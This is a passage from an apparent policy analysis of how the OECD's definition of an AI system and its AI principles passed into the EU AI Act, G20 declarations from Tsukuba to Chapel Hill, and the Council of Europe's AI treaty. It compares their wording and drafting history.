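Most of the new vocabulary had already appeared in EU drafts. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal of 2021, "infers" in the governments' text of 2022, and "explicit or implicit" and "physical" in Parliament's draft of March 2023. The OECD described the update as a timely occasion to align its definition with rules under negotiation elsewhere, "including in the European Union and Japan", and said that this would reinforce its own position in AI governance. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new text.

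None of this proves that the OECD copied the EU drafts. Many EU governments belong to the OECD, and members of the European Parliament may have known what the OECD committee was considering. *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, an unsigned article from the time, reports that Parliament worded its text to anticipate the revision, and that the trilogue negotiators set the definition aside until the OECD had finished. The article names no source for these claims, but its statement that EU policymakers had seen the new definition since mid-October fits the date the committee approved it.

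The EU institutions reached a political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. A draft of the convention that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December already contained the new definition. In the explanatory report on the finished treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the definition comes from the OECD text of 8 November 2023. Its reasons include the quality of the OECD's work and the wish to harmonise terms across countries. The OECD (2024) told its ministers in the spring that both the AI Act and the convention had adopted its updated definition.

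### A comparison in three-word runs

The OECD's statement is nearly right for the convention but somewhat overstated for the AI Act, based on a count of shared three-word runs. The count ignores punctuation and capital letters and treats "machine-based" as one word. The first run in the OECD's 2023 definition is "An AI system", the next is "AI system is", and so on to the end of each sentence. A sentence of n words contains n − 2 runs, so the definition's sentences of 37 and 13 words contain 35 + 11 = 46. The table gives the number of these runs that also occur in each of the other texts.

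| Text | Date | Runs shared with the OECD's 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, original definition | May 2019 | 9 of 46 (20%) |
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| EU governments' text | November 2022 | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Parliament's text | June 2023 | 11 of 46 (24%) |
| AI Act, final | 2024 | 33 of 46 (72%) |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | 37 of 46 (80%) |

The figure for the convention understates the similarity, because its drafters wrote out "artificial intelligence" in full. If that counts as "AI", the number rises to 39. Four of the remaining seven runs don't match because treaties define a term with "means", where the OECD wrote "is". The other three don't match because the convention has "may influence" instead of "can influence", which is the only other difference between the two texts.

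The AI Act lacks 13 of the OECD's runs. Four are again missing because the Act uses "means", and the other nine because it puts autonomy and adaptiveness in the middle of the definition, whereas the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence at the end.

Of the 52 runs in the AI Act's definition, 19 are absent from the OECD's 2023 text, and nine of those 19 occur in Parliament's text of June 2023. The negotiators therefore kept Parliament's opening, with its "varying levels of autonomy", and attached the OECD's new wording to it. They added little of their own except "may exhibit adaptiveness". The number of shared runs rose from 11 to 33 after June 2023, which is strong evidence that the OECD's revision, as well as its 2019 text, shaped the law.

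The Act also kept the phrase "operate with varying levels", which came from the OECD's 2019 definition and reached the Act through Parliament. The OECD had removed the phrase because it worried that readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time, rather than differences in autonomy between systems.

### What the different words do in law

The AI Act moved autonomy into the middle of the OECD's definition, turning a description into a requirement. In the OECD's text, AI systems "vary" in autonomy, which does not exclude a system with very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as a necessary condition under the Act, so a system that people operate entirely by hand is outside the law. The condition excludes few systems in practice, because the Commission accepts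 a system that produces the output by itself after a person types in the input. Anything that infers how to generate outputs will usually meet that standard.

"May exhibit adaptiveness" has the opposite function. The Commission reads "may" as making adaptiveness optional, so a system that never learns after release can still be an AI system. Without that word, a developer could have argued that a chatbot whose model stays fixed between updates falls outside the Act. The OECD's wording leads to much the same result, since systems that vary in adaptiveness can include some that have none.

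The difference between "can influence" and "may influence" is harder to interpret. "Can" suggests a capability and "may" a possibility, so a lawyer could argue that the convention covers slightly more. The Council of Europe's explanatory report attaches no significance to the change and presents the definition as the OECD's. A different provision narrows the treaty's reach by confining it to systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

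Wording also passed from the EU to the Council of Europe. Recital 12 of the AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The explanatory report uses the same ten words to distinguish AI from simpler software, and its drafters list the Act among the texts they took into account.

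### The vagueness that came with the wording

An imprecise definition does little harm in a recommendation, because governments can apply it as they see fit, but under a regulation that carries fines, a company has to know whether its product is covered. When the OECD explained the revision, it conceded that applying so short a definition would depend on "complex and technical considerations", and it promised an explanatory memorandum.

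EU legislators left the same work to the Commission, which Article 96 of the AI Act required to write guidelines on the definition. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, along with the Act's first prohibitions. The Commission approved draft guidelines four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July. They divide the definition into seven elements and cite the OECD's memorandum for the idea that a system has a building phase and a use phase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

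Inference is the most important element of the definition. According to the Commission, it separates AI from other software and covers both machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission excludes four groups: systems that improve or approximate long-established optimisation methods, basic data processing such as sorting a database, classical heuristics such as a chess program that applies fixed rules, and simple predictions such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

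These exclusions are hard to find in the definition itself. The Commission admits that some excluded systems "have the capacity to infer in a narrow manner" and that others technically rely on machine learning. It excludes them because it considers what they do too basic, and it suggests that many years of established use are a sign of this. Article 3(1) mentions neither age nor sophistication. The Commission gives logistic regression, a statistical technique for estimating the probability of an outcome, as an example of an established method, but the EU governments' 2022 text had listed it among the techniques that count towards AI. The guidelines also classify early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI in one passage but refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another.

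The law firm Linklaters, in *Guidance on "AI systems"*, called the definition opaque and wrote that the guidelines "muddy the waters further". White & Case, another law firm, writes in *AI Watch*, its tracker of AI rules around the world, that the wording leaves "substantial doubt". However, the doubt affects fewer companies than these comments suggest. The Commission points out that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because its duties apply only to prohibited, high-risk and certain other uses.

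A deeper gap is the lack of a clear line between a model and a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of a system and 43 of a model. Most definitions in regulations and standards went back to the OECD, and the OECD's successive changes made the ambiguity worse. The ambiguity matters because the AI Act imposes some duties on model providers and others on system providers.

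Sun and her colleagues illustrate the problem with Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The data protection authority acted against the service, although the personal data at issue may already have been embedded in the underlying model. The researchers propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The Commission's guidelines do not address the question.

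The OECD's wording is only one cause of the uncertainty, because the alternatives were vague too. The last item in the Commission's 2021 list of techniques could have brought nearly any computer program under the law, although the list looked more precise. Borrowing the OECD's wording still let the negotiators avoid finding a better definition and postpone the question of where ordinary software ends until the law was in force.

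EU legislators have since had an opportunity to rewrite the definition in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, but they appear to have left it unchanged. The National Law Review reported that month that the package postponed the duties on high-risk systems and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. White & Case's tracker, which takes the amendment into account, still describes the Act's definition as based on the OECD's but not identical to it.

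### A new name in Washington

American lawmakers borrowed from the OECD before the Europeans did. Trincado Castán notes that Congress wrote the 2019 definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD's 2023 revision did not change that law, because only Congress can amend a statute. The United States still took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations as an observer, and so helped draft a treaty that uses the revised definition.

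On 29 September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. A president can immediately change the wording of press releases and agency websites, but changing who falls under a law takes legislation.

American policymakers also feel less need for a single definition than European ones. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators and regulators, assumes that no definition of AI is correct for every purpose and advises them to choose one that suits the law they are writing. Several US states have proposed differing definitions. European legislators wanted a single definition, and when the Commission proposed a law on liability for harm caused by AI in 2022, it referred to the AI Act's definition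 instead of writing a new one.

### Floor, ceiling or neither

A definition determines which systems a text covers, so it acts as a floor if later texts cover at least those systems. The convention meets this test almost literally, since its explanatory report says that countries may specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that wanted a narrower definition would have to argue against it.

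The AI Act is a weaker case. It kept the OECD's wording, but its preamble and the Commission's guidelines excluded some systems. These exclusions are hard to defend as clarifications on the ground that simple software never inferred anything, because the Commission admits that some excluded systems do infer. The OECD definition's minimum coverage therefore held for the kinds of AI that prompted the law but was slightly reduced for older statistical tools.

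The wording also appears to have constrained the negotiators. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had proposed limiting the definition to machine learning and some optimisation methods, and the governments' text named particular techniques. Both were narrower than the OECD's definition, and neither was adopted. Parliament's stated reason was compatibility with other countries' rules, not reluctance to retreat from what European governments had accepted in 2019. The OECD's text served mainly as a common point on which negotiators could settle, a weaker constraint than a commitment they would be embarrassed to abandon.

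The OECD definition left room for a broader law. Trincado Castán observes that a "machine-based system" could include conventional programs that have been on sale for decades. Some academics wanted the EU to regulate software in general, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to cover automated decision-making systems whether or not they used AI. They did not succeed. The exclusion in recital 12 limited the law's scope, after companies had objected to the breadth of the Commission's first draft.

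The next revision of the OECD definition will be more difficult than the one in 2023, when European drafters could follow the change within weeks because the AI Act and the convention were both still being negotiated. If the OECD changed the definition now, the EU would have to amend a regulation and the Council of Europe a treaty before the three texts matched again. The Commission can update its guidelines without new legislation, so any adjustment in the EU is likely to happen in the guidelines first.

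## The OECD principles in G20 declarations

The OECD's 2019 recommendation consists mostly of five principles and some advice to governments, which spread by a different route from its definition of an AI system. Within six weeks of the recommendation's adoption, the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, had welcomed a near copy of both.

### What the G20 copied and left out

The first principle is that everyone with a stake in AI should use it to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality. The second is that "AI actors", the OECD's name for those with an active role in building or running AI, should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The third, on transparency, is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome. The fourth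 is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the fifth is that AI actors should be accountable for upholding the other four. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, workers' skills and international cooperation.

G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and annexed "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. The annex (G20, 2019) contains all five OECD principles and all five recommendations, with the wording unchanged apart from American spelling, a few hyphens and some punctuation.

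The ministers left the OECD's preamble and definitions out of the annex. The preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and mentions AI's implications for democracy. The OECD's definition of "AI actors" covers any organisation that deploys or operates AI, which would include a police force or a ministry. Without that definition, a G20 government can read the term as meaning companies.

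The OECD also asks governments that sign up to "promote and implement" the principles, and instructs one of its committees to report on progress after five years. The G20 ministers replaced these clauses with a single sentence, which "supports" the five principles and "takes note of" the five recommendations. The recommendations are all addressed to governments, so the ministers backed the advice to people who build and run AI but gave no opinion on the advice to themselves. At least one government presumably refused a stronger verb, but the drafts are not public.

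### What China and Russia accepted

The G20 kept the OECD's phrase "human rights and democratic values" word for word. Thirteen of the nineteen G20 countries had already accepted it, eleven as OECD members and Argentina and Brazil as non-members that had signed the recommendation. The six that had not were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

These six could accept it without committing to much. The sentence applies to AI actors, not states, and says only that they "should" respect human rights. The phrase "democratic values" worked as constructive ambiguity, whether or not anyone intended it to, because the annex does not explain what those values are and the Chinese government already counted democracy among its "core socialist values".

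The leaders kept more distance from the text. At Osaka on 29 June, they committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and, in the same sentence, welcomed the "non-binding" G20 principles, "drawn from" the OECD recommendation, according to the copy in "The World and Japan" Database (2019).

Each of these verbs commits a state to something different. The OECD's Council adopted the recommendation, and the OECD describes such a text as a political commitment that governments will do their best to implement. "Drawn from" only identifies the source of the words. The phrase probably also helped China and Russia, which could accept the words without endorsing an organisation they do not belong to. To "welcome" a document is to approve of something others produced, in this case the ministers. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks whether G20 members keep their promises,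 lists the human-centred approach among the Osaka commitments but puts the welcoming clause in square brackets, apparently as context.

### From "welcome" to "acknowledge"

The G20 strengthened its support once, a year later, in July 2020. Under the Saudi presidency, digital ministers supported the recommendations to governments as well as the principles, and wrote that "we each commit to advance" them in line with national priorities. This left each government to decide what counted as advancing the principles. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces the passage, which also refers to an annex of examples of national policies.

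After that, G20 leaders mostly reaffirmed the principles. At New Delhi in September 2023, they reaffirmed their commitment to the "G20 AI Principles (2019)" and promised to pursue a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They also listed subjects that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight, but did not say who should address them. The Rio declaration of November 2024 repeated much of this passage and reaffirmed the principles alongside the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in 2021.

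The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. CGTN's *G20 leaders reach consensus on major global challenges in declaration* (2025) reported broad agreement among those present. But the declaration was of little use as agreed language against the United States, which took over the presidency days later and could say it had never accepted the text.

| Meeting | Who | Verb applied to the 2019 text |
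|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba, June 2019 | Ministers | "Supports" the principles, "takes note of" the recommendations |
| Osaka, June 2019 | Leaders | "Welcome" |
| Saudi presidency, July 2020 | Ministers | "Support" both parts, "commit to advance" |
| New Delhi, September 2023 | Leaders | "Reaffirm our commitment to" |
| Rio, November 2024 | Leaders | "Reaffirm" |
| Chapel Hill, September 2026 | Ministers | "Acknowledge" |

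None of these meetings changed the annex's wording. The New Delhi and Rio declarations added new subjects, but the G20 reaffirmed the 2019 text instead of renegotiating it.

### The revision the G20 did not follow

The OECD's members had required a report on their recommendation after five years. It found that several provisions needed updating, and ministers revised the recommendation on 3 May 2024, six months after the change to the definition. The G20 had left out the clause that required the report, so nothing in its own text prompted a review.

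| Subject | 2019 text (OECD and G20) | OECD text since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Capacity for human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", also to deal with misuse |
| False information | Not mentioned | AI actors should address disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |
| Faulty systems | Should not pose unreasonable safety risks | People should also be able to override, repair or shut them down |
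| Explanations | Should let affected people understand the outcome | Plain information on how the system reached it, "where feasible and useful" |
| Regulation | Governments should review their own frameworks | They should also cooperate to make frameworks compatible |

The members also renamed the second principle from "Human-centred values and fairness" to a heading that begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Most of the changes add to the expectations in the 2019 text. The exception is the row on explanations, where the revision introduced the qualifier "where feasible and useful", although both versions let AI actors adjust what they disclose to the context.

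The G20 never made the same changes, so governments that cite the G20 principles cite wording that the OECD has replaced. No public record shows that a G20 member proposed the OECD's revision and failed. Supporters of the human rights clause might have preferred to leave the annex alone, because any member could have asked to delete the clause once the text was open, and the others could not have outvoted that member under consensus.

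### What the ministers wrote at Chapel Hill

Under the American presidency, ministers meeting at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, issued a statement on innovation on 2 September 2026, together with a new set of principles, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling consensus in the G20 "no small feat". The ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", wording that allows for absent members. Trump had said he would not invite South Africa to that year's summit.

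In their main statement, the G20 ministers "acknowledge" previous work, "including the G20 AI Principles". They use the same verb in a separate text on AI skills, where they describe the 2019 principles as notable (G20, 2026). None of the three documents contains the words "human rights", "democratic" or "rule of law". The ministers instead promise to respect "fundamental freedoms" and call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. In 2019, their predecessors at least took note that governments should actively cooperate to advance the principles.

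In 2026 the ministers kept the themes of the 2019 recommendations, which the G20 had only noted at Tsukuba, and dropped much of the language that it had supported. Investment in research, controlled testing, training for workers and technical standards all return at length, and "pro-innovation", the New Delhi phrase, heads the first part of the main statement. This does not prove that the ministers worked from the old text, since the American government favoured research and light regulation anyway.

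Washington did not get everything it wanted in the Carolina Principles. On the day the meeting opened, Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, cited a White House official as saying that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) then described the principles as calling on governments to avoid such bodies, but no sentence in them does so. The ministers aim to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on gaps, wording that a country with an AI regulator can accept.

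The ministers also left the 2019 annex unchanged. Every member, including the European governments, would have had to agree to delete the human rights clause. Writing a separate text on "emerging technologies" did not require agreement on the clause, and the host country could set the terms of the first draft.

### Shared words and what they prove

Texts on AI share a good deal of vocabulary, as we would expect when so much wording passes between forums. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) collected thirteen documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher read six of them closely, labelled the concepts in each, and found 75 different concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents.

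The number of concepts per document makes it possible to estimate how much overlap chance would produce. It was 51 for the EU expert group's guidelines, 39 for the OECD recommendation, 45 for the G20 statement, 49 for the UNESCO recommendation, 30 for the Council of Europe convention and 59 for the AI Act. If each document were a random selection from the 75 concepts, the expected number common to all six would be

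75 × (51/75) × (39/75) × (45/75) × (49/75) × (30/75) × (59/75) ≈ 3.3

The observed 18 is more than five times that, and the highest possible figure is 30, the total for the convention. (The study's description of its method names a UN report as the sixth document, but its table of results gives the convention.)

The overlap therefore cannot be a coincidence, but it need not come from copying, since anyone who writes about governing AI will mention risk, privacy and transparency. The OECD's committee approved its draft in March 2019 and the EU's expert group published its guidelines in April, but these dates don't show whether either text drew on the other. Each could have influenced the other through earlier drafts or shared experts.

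The G20's figure shows another weakness of counting concepts. The annex has the same principles as the OECD recommendation and less text around them, yet the G20 scored 45 concepts and the OECD 39, probably because the researcher coded the whole ministerial statement, which also covers trade and the digital economy. Human rights is listed as a key concept for the OECD but not for the G20, although the sentence on human rights is identical in both. Golpayegani and colleagues are themselves cautious, finding that institutions converge on terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" while attaching different values to them, which they call "same terminology, different values".

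All thirteen documents come from bodies in which Western governments have a large say. A text that China wrote for its own forum is a harder test. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference met in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, with official representatives, companies and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the full text of the hosts' fifteen-point statement. A chair's statement needs only the chair's consent. Beijing Review published this one on the opening day as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), so it cannot record what delegates concluded over the four days.

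The statement does not use the terms "human rights", "democratic", "rule of law" or "trustworthy", and it does not mention the OECD or the G20. It does contain some related ideas, including a "people-centered approach", the protection of personal information, mechanisms for tracing what AI agents do, and a call to keep AI "always" under human control. But the rights it mentions belong mainly to workers and countries, and fairness is chiefly about how rich and poor countries share power and resources. "People-centred" is also an established phrase in Chinese official writing on many other policies, so it need not have come from the OECD.

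The hosts turned to the United Nations and its resolutions for authority. *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summarises an article in which the Shanghai scholar Yao Xu treats the statement's fifteen points as a new framework. At the same conference, governments signed an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organisation's principles include respect for sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations.

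China accepted the words "human rights and democratic values" in the G20 in 2019 but left them out of texts it drafted itself. The United States, which had supported the words, also omitted them when it hosted. Both governments emphasized sovereignty instead, although the United States objected to international regulation, while China objected to Western leadership of it.

### A floor that lasted until 2024

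Up to the Rio summit, the 2019 wording met the test for a floor. The leaders kept naming the principles, and in New Delhi and Rio they mentioned human rights in their own paragraphs. The constraint was light, since a government can easily keep wording that says only what undefined actors "should" do. Shared preference may also partly explain why the wording lasted, because most members had signed the OECD original.

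The Chapel Hill texts do not meet the test. Acknowledging a principle is weaker than supporting it, and "fundamental freedoms" is narrower than human rights, which also cover matters such as work and education. Governments can still quote the annex, but its influence on the newest G20 wording is hard to find.

The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. In 2024 the OECD's members wanted stronger language and got it in their own organisation but not in the G20. That is consistent with a ceiling, but without a failed proposal to strengthen the G20 text, it is equally consistent with governments never having thought the attempt worthwhile. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2026, the G20 principles were not a floor, and the evidence does not show that they were a ceiling.

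The G20's leaders have yet to endorse the Carolina Principles, which The Star reported would go to them for formal adoption at their December 2026 summit in Florida. A dispute over trade could prevent that. Базанов and Костина (2026) reported in *Заключить контакт*, published in the Russian newspaper Izvestia on 4 December, that members were still divided over the summit declaration because the United States wanted new rules for world trade. If the leaders don't agree on a declaration, the 2019 principles will keep a form of approval from the leaders that the Carolina Principles lack.

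## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

Many of the governments that accepted the OECD principles as a recommendation later helped write the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on the same subjects. The convention is the most direct test so far of what happens to non-binding principles when states turn them into legal duties. Four of its drafts are public, so readers can follow a provision from one version to the next, which the G20's closed drafting does not allow.

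### The committee and its drafts

In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In its 2020 report, the committee preferred a new treaty to another non-binding text or an update of older treaties, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants. The committee's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began work in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under the mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI advances its work*, the new committee had to build on the Council of Europe's own standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators therefore never had to argue about whether the text should be binding, and their official starting point was European human rights law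 rather than the OECD principles.

The committee's chair circulated a "zero draft" in June 2022. ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) gives the deadline as November 2023, which the committee missed by about four months. The European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 EU countries, caused part of the delay. It did not want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, then still under debate, so it slowed the talks until EU governments gave it negotiating instructions in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023.

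Each member state had a vote, while eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without one. Hoxtell's interviewees nevertheless described the United States and the Commission as the two dominant parties. The Americans could not block the text, but they had influence because the Europeans wanted a treaty that would apply beyond Europe, and the Americans could decline to sign.

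Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities and companies could attend the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. Statewatch, which published the first draft in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the United States, as did Javadi in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. Officials told Hoxtell that governments wanted to work quickly and prevent leaks. Hoxtell credits the campaigners with some gains, including the duty to assess the impact of AI on human rights. A version of that duty was already in the chair's first draft, though the campaigners may have helped to keep it in.

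### What "shall" requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty sets out what each party "shall" do, while the OECD principles mostly use "should" and are addressed to "AI actors".

| Subject | OECD principles, 2019 | Treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and autonomy | AI actors should respect them | Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to respect them |
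| Transparency and oversight | AI actors should commit to transparency and let people challenge outcomes | Measures to ensure that "adequate" requirements are in place |
| Accountability | AI actors should answer for how their systems work | Measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Non-discrimination | AI actors should respect it | Measures "with a view to ensuring" it, as existing law provides |
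| Privacy | AI actors should respect it | Measures to ensure that privacy rights are protected, including through existing law |
| Reliability | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe | Measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |

The treaty changes who must act as well as the verb. The OECD's transparency principle is a recommendation addressed to developers themselves, whereas the treaty requires governments to have rules in place and puts no direct obligation on developers.

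The phrase "adopt or maintain" makes that duty lighter than it looks. According to the treaty's explanatory report, as cited in a law firm's summary on LexBlog, parties may either take new measures or apply existing ones. A country with a general data protection law can point to it and may not need to pass anything new on privacy. The word "maintain" still imposes a limit, because a party that repealed its privacy law without replacing it would be in breach.

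The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required governments to "ensure" that AI respected equality and that privacy was protected, which lawyers would call a duty to achieve a result. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January of that year, kept "ensure" but added "in accordance with its domestic law" in several articles. By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required governments in most articles only to take "necessary" or "appropriate" measures to ensure the result. The December 2023 draft uses "adopt or maintain measures" nearly throughout. Its accountability article also has the words "that seek" in square brackets before "to ensure", so at least one delegation wanted the duty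 weaker still. The final article omits those words.

Negotiators weakened other commitments more. The June 2022 draft required governments to ensure that AI systems met requirements for safety, security, data quality and robustness. The final article on reliability mentions quality and security only as requirements that a party's measures "could include", and it does not mention safety or robustness. Its requirements are weaker than what the OECD called for in 2019, even though the article uses the word "shall".

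The first two drafts gave people a right to human review of decisions an AI system made about them. The final text provides for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", and human review appears only as an example in the explanatory report. The treaty also has no separate article on the OECD's first principle, that AI should benefit people and the planet. The December draft still contained an article on preserving health, with the environment in brackets. Both subjects ended up in the preamble, which encourages parties to consider them.

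In a few places the treaty goes further than the OECD principles. Parties must ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority, but only to the extent that the parties' existing international obligations require remedies. Each party must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years of joining. No court or tribunal enforces these duties. The first draft mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice as ways to settle disputes if the parties agreed, but the final text mentions only negotiation and other peaceful means of the parties' choice.

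### Private companies

Two limits on the treaty's scope caused most of the argument, and the drafts show how each developed.

| Version | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, like public bodies | Only national defence is excluded, but security can justify restricting some individual rights |
| January 2023 | Covered, with a separate chapter on goods and services | Only national defence is excluded |
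| July 2023 | No distinction between public and private | A ground for exceptions to the principles where existing law allows them |
| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options, and defence is excluded |
| Final, 2024 | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Parties need not apply the treaty, and defence is excluded |

The chair's first draft covered AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The United States told the committee from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI and for companies acting on their behalf. The Biden administration already had the authority to regulate both, while Congress had passed no general law on AI in the private sector. *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024) reports that Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted to limit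 the treaty to public bodies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, as the AI Act does, but was willing to let states exempt themselves.

By December 2023 the Council of Europe draft listed three options for the treaty's disputed scope. The first covered all AI systems that could interfere with human rights. The second applied the treaty to public authorities and required governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third formally covered everyone but let governments deal with companies "progressively".

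The final text is closest to the second. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

Hoxtell calls this an opt-in system and a victory for Washington, while Javadi calls much the same result an opt-out. Neither label fits very well, because a party cannot simply ignore companies but could argue that voluntary schemes are appropriate measures. The Commission secured the compulsory declaration, which at least obliges a government to state its choice in public.

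Earlier soft wording caused none of this. The OECD principles apply to companies at least as much as to governments, and the United States had supported them. It was willing to tell its companies what they "should" do in a recommendation, but not to make that a treaty obligation its own law did not yet provide for.

### National security

The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it because American officials expected the text to become a global standard and thought a state such as China should not be able to join while exempting its surveillance systems. The Commission could not agree because its instructions from EU governments did not cover national security.

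That position came out of the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not mention national security. EU governments insisted on excluding national security too, citing the EU treaty, which leaves it to each country. Once they had settled this for the Act, the Commission took the same position into the Council of Europe negotiations.

The drafts show that earlier wording limited the treaty on national security, but that wording came from the draft AI Act rather than from a declaration. The OECD principles contain no national security exception to borrow. The wording was not the only cause, since EU governments wanted their intelligence services excluded from both texts and would probably have demanded the exclusion even without the AI Act.

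The exception also widened in the last months of the talks. In three of the four options from December 2023, a party could exempt only activities that protected "essential" national security interests, and only "if" it conducted them in line with international law. The final article drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that such activities are conducted" consistently with international law. Hoxtell counts this sentence as a success for campaigners. It is stronger than a bare exemption but weaker than those December options, because it assumes compliance with international law where they made it a condition. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* calls the formula "particularly elastic" and points out that governments have invoked national security even to justify tariffs on steel.

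### An EU country under both texts

Article 22 of the treaty is a saving clause that leaves each party free to grant "a wider measure of protection". Its wording has hardly changed since the first draft, and the July 2023 draft lists it among the few provisions the committee had provisionally agreed. It repeats almost word for word a clause in the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, which makes it the clearest example of agreed language in the treaty.

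The EU's AI Act prohibits employers from using cameras that infer employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The first draft of the Council of Europe's treaty had a list of prohibited uses, which included public authorities using biometrics to infer emotions. The final treaty has no such list and only requires each party to "assess the need" for a ban on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

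If the EU ratifies the treaty, Belgium will be bound by both texts. The employer could not rely on the treaty to justify the cameras, because Article 22 leaves the stricter European ban in place. Under Article 27, Belgium and France would continue to apply EU rules between themselves. The treaty would apply in full between Belgium and a party outside the EU, such as Japan if it ratifies. Japan could allow the same cameras at home if it addressed the risks in some appropriate way.

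The clause allows countries to give stronger protection but does not require them to keep it. If the EU repealed its ban, Belgium could allow the cameras without breaching the treaty. It would still have to consider whether a ban was necessary, address the risks and make sure that people could seek a remedy where human rights law requires one. The treaty's minimum is well below the law that EU countries already apply, so it would matter to them mainly if that law became weaker. EU officials knew during the talks that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, which made it easier for them to accept loose wording.

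### Signatures without entry into force

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed it that September. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Montenegro, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay had also signed by September 2025, bringing the total to 17.

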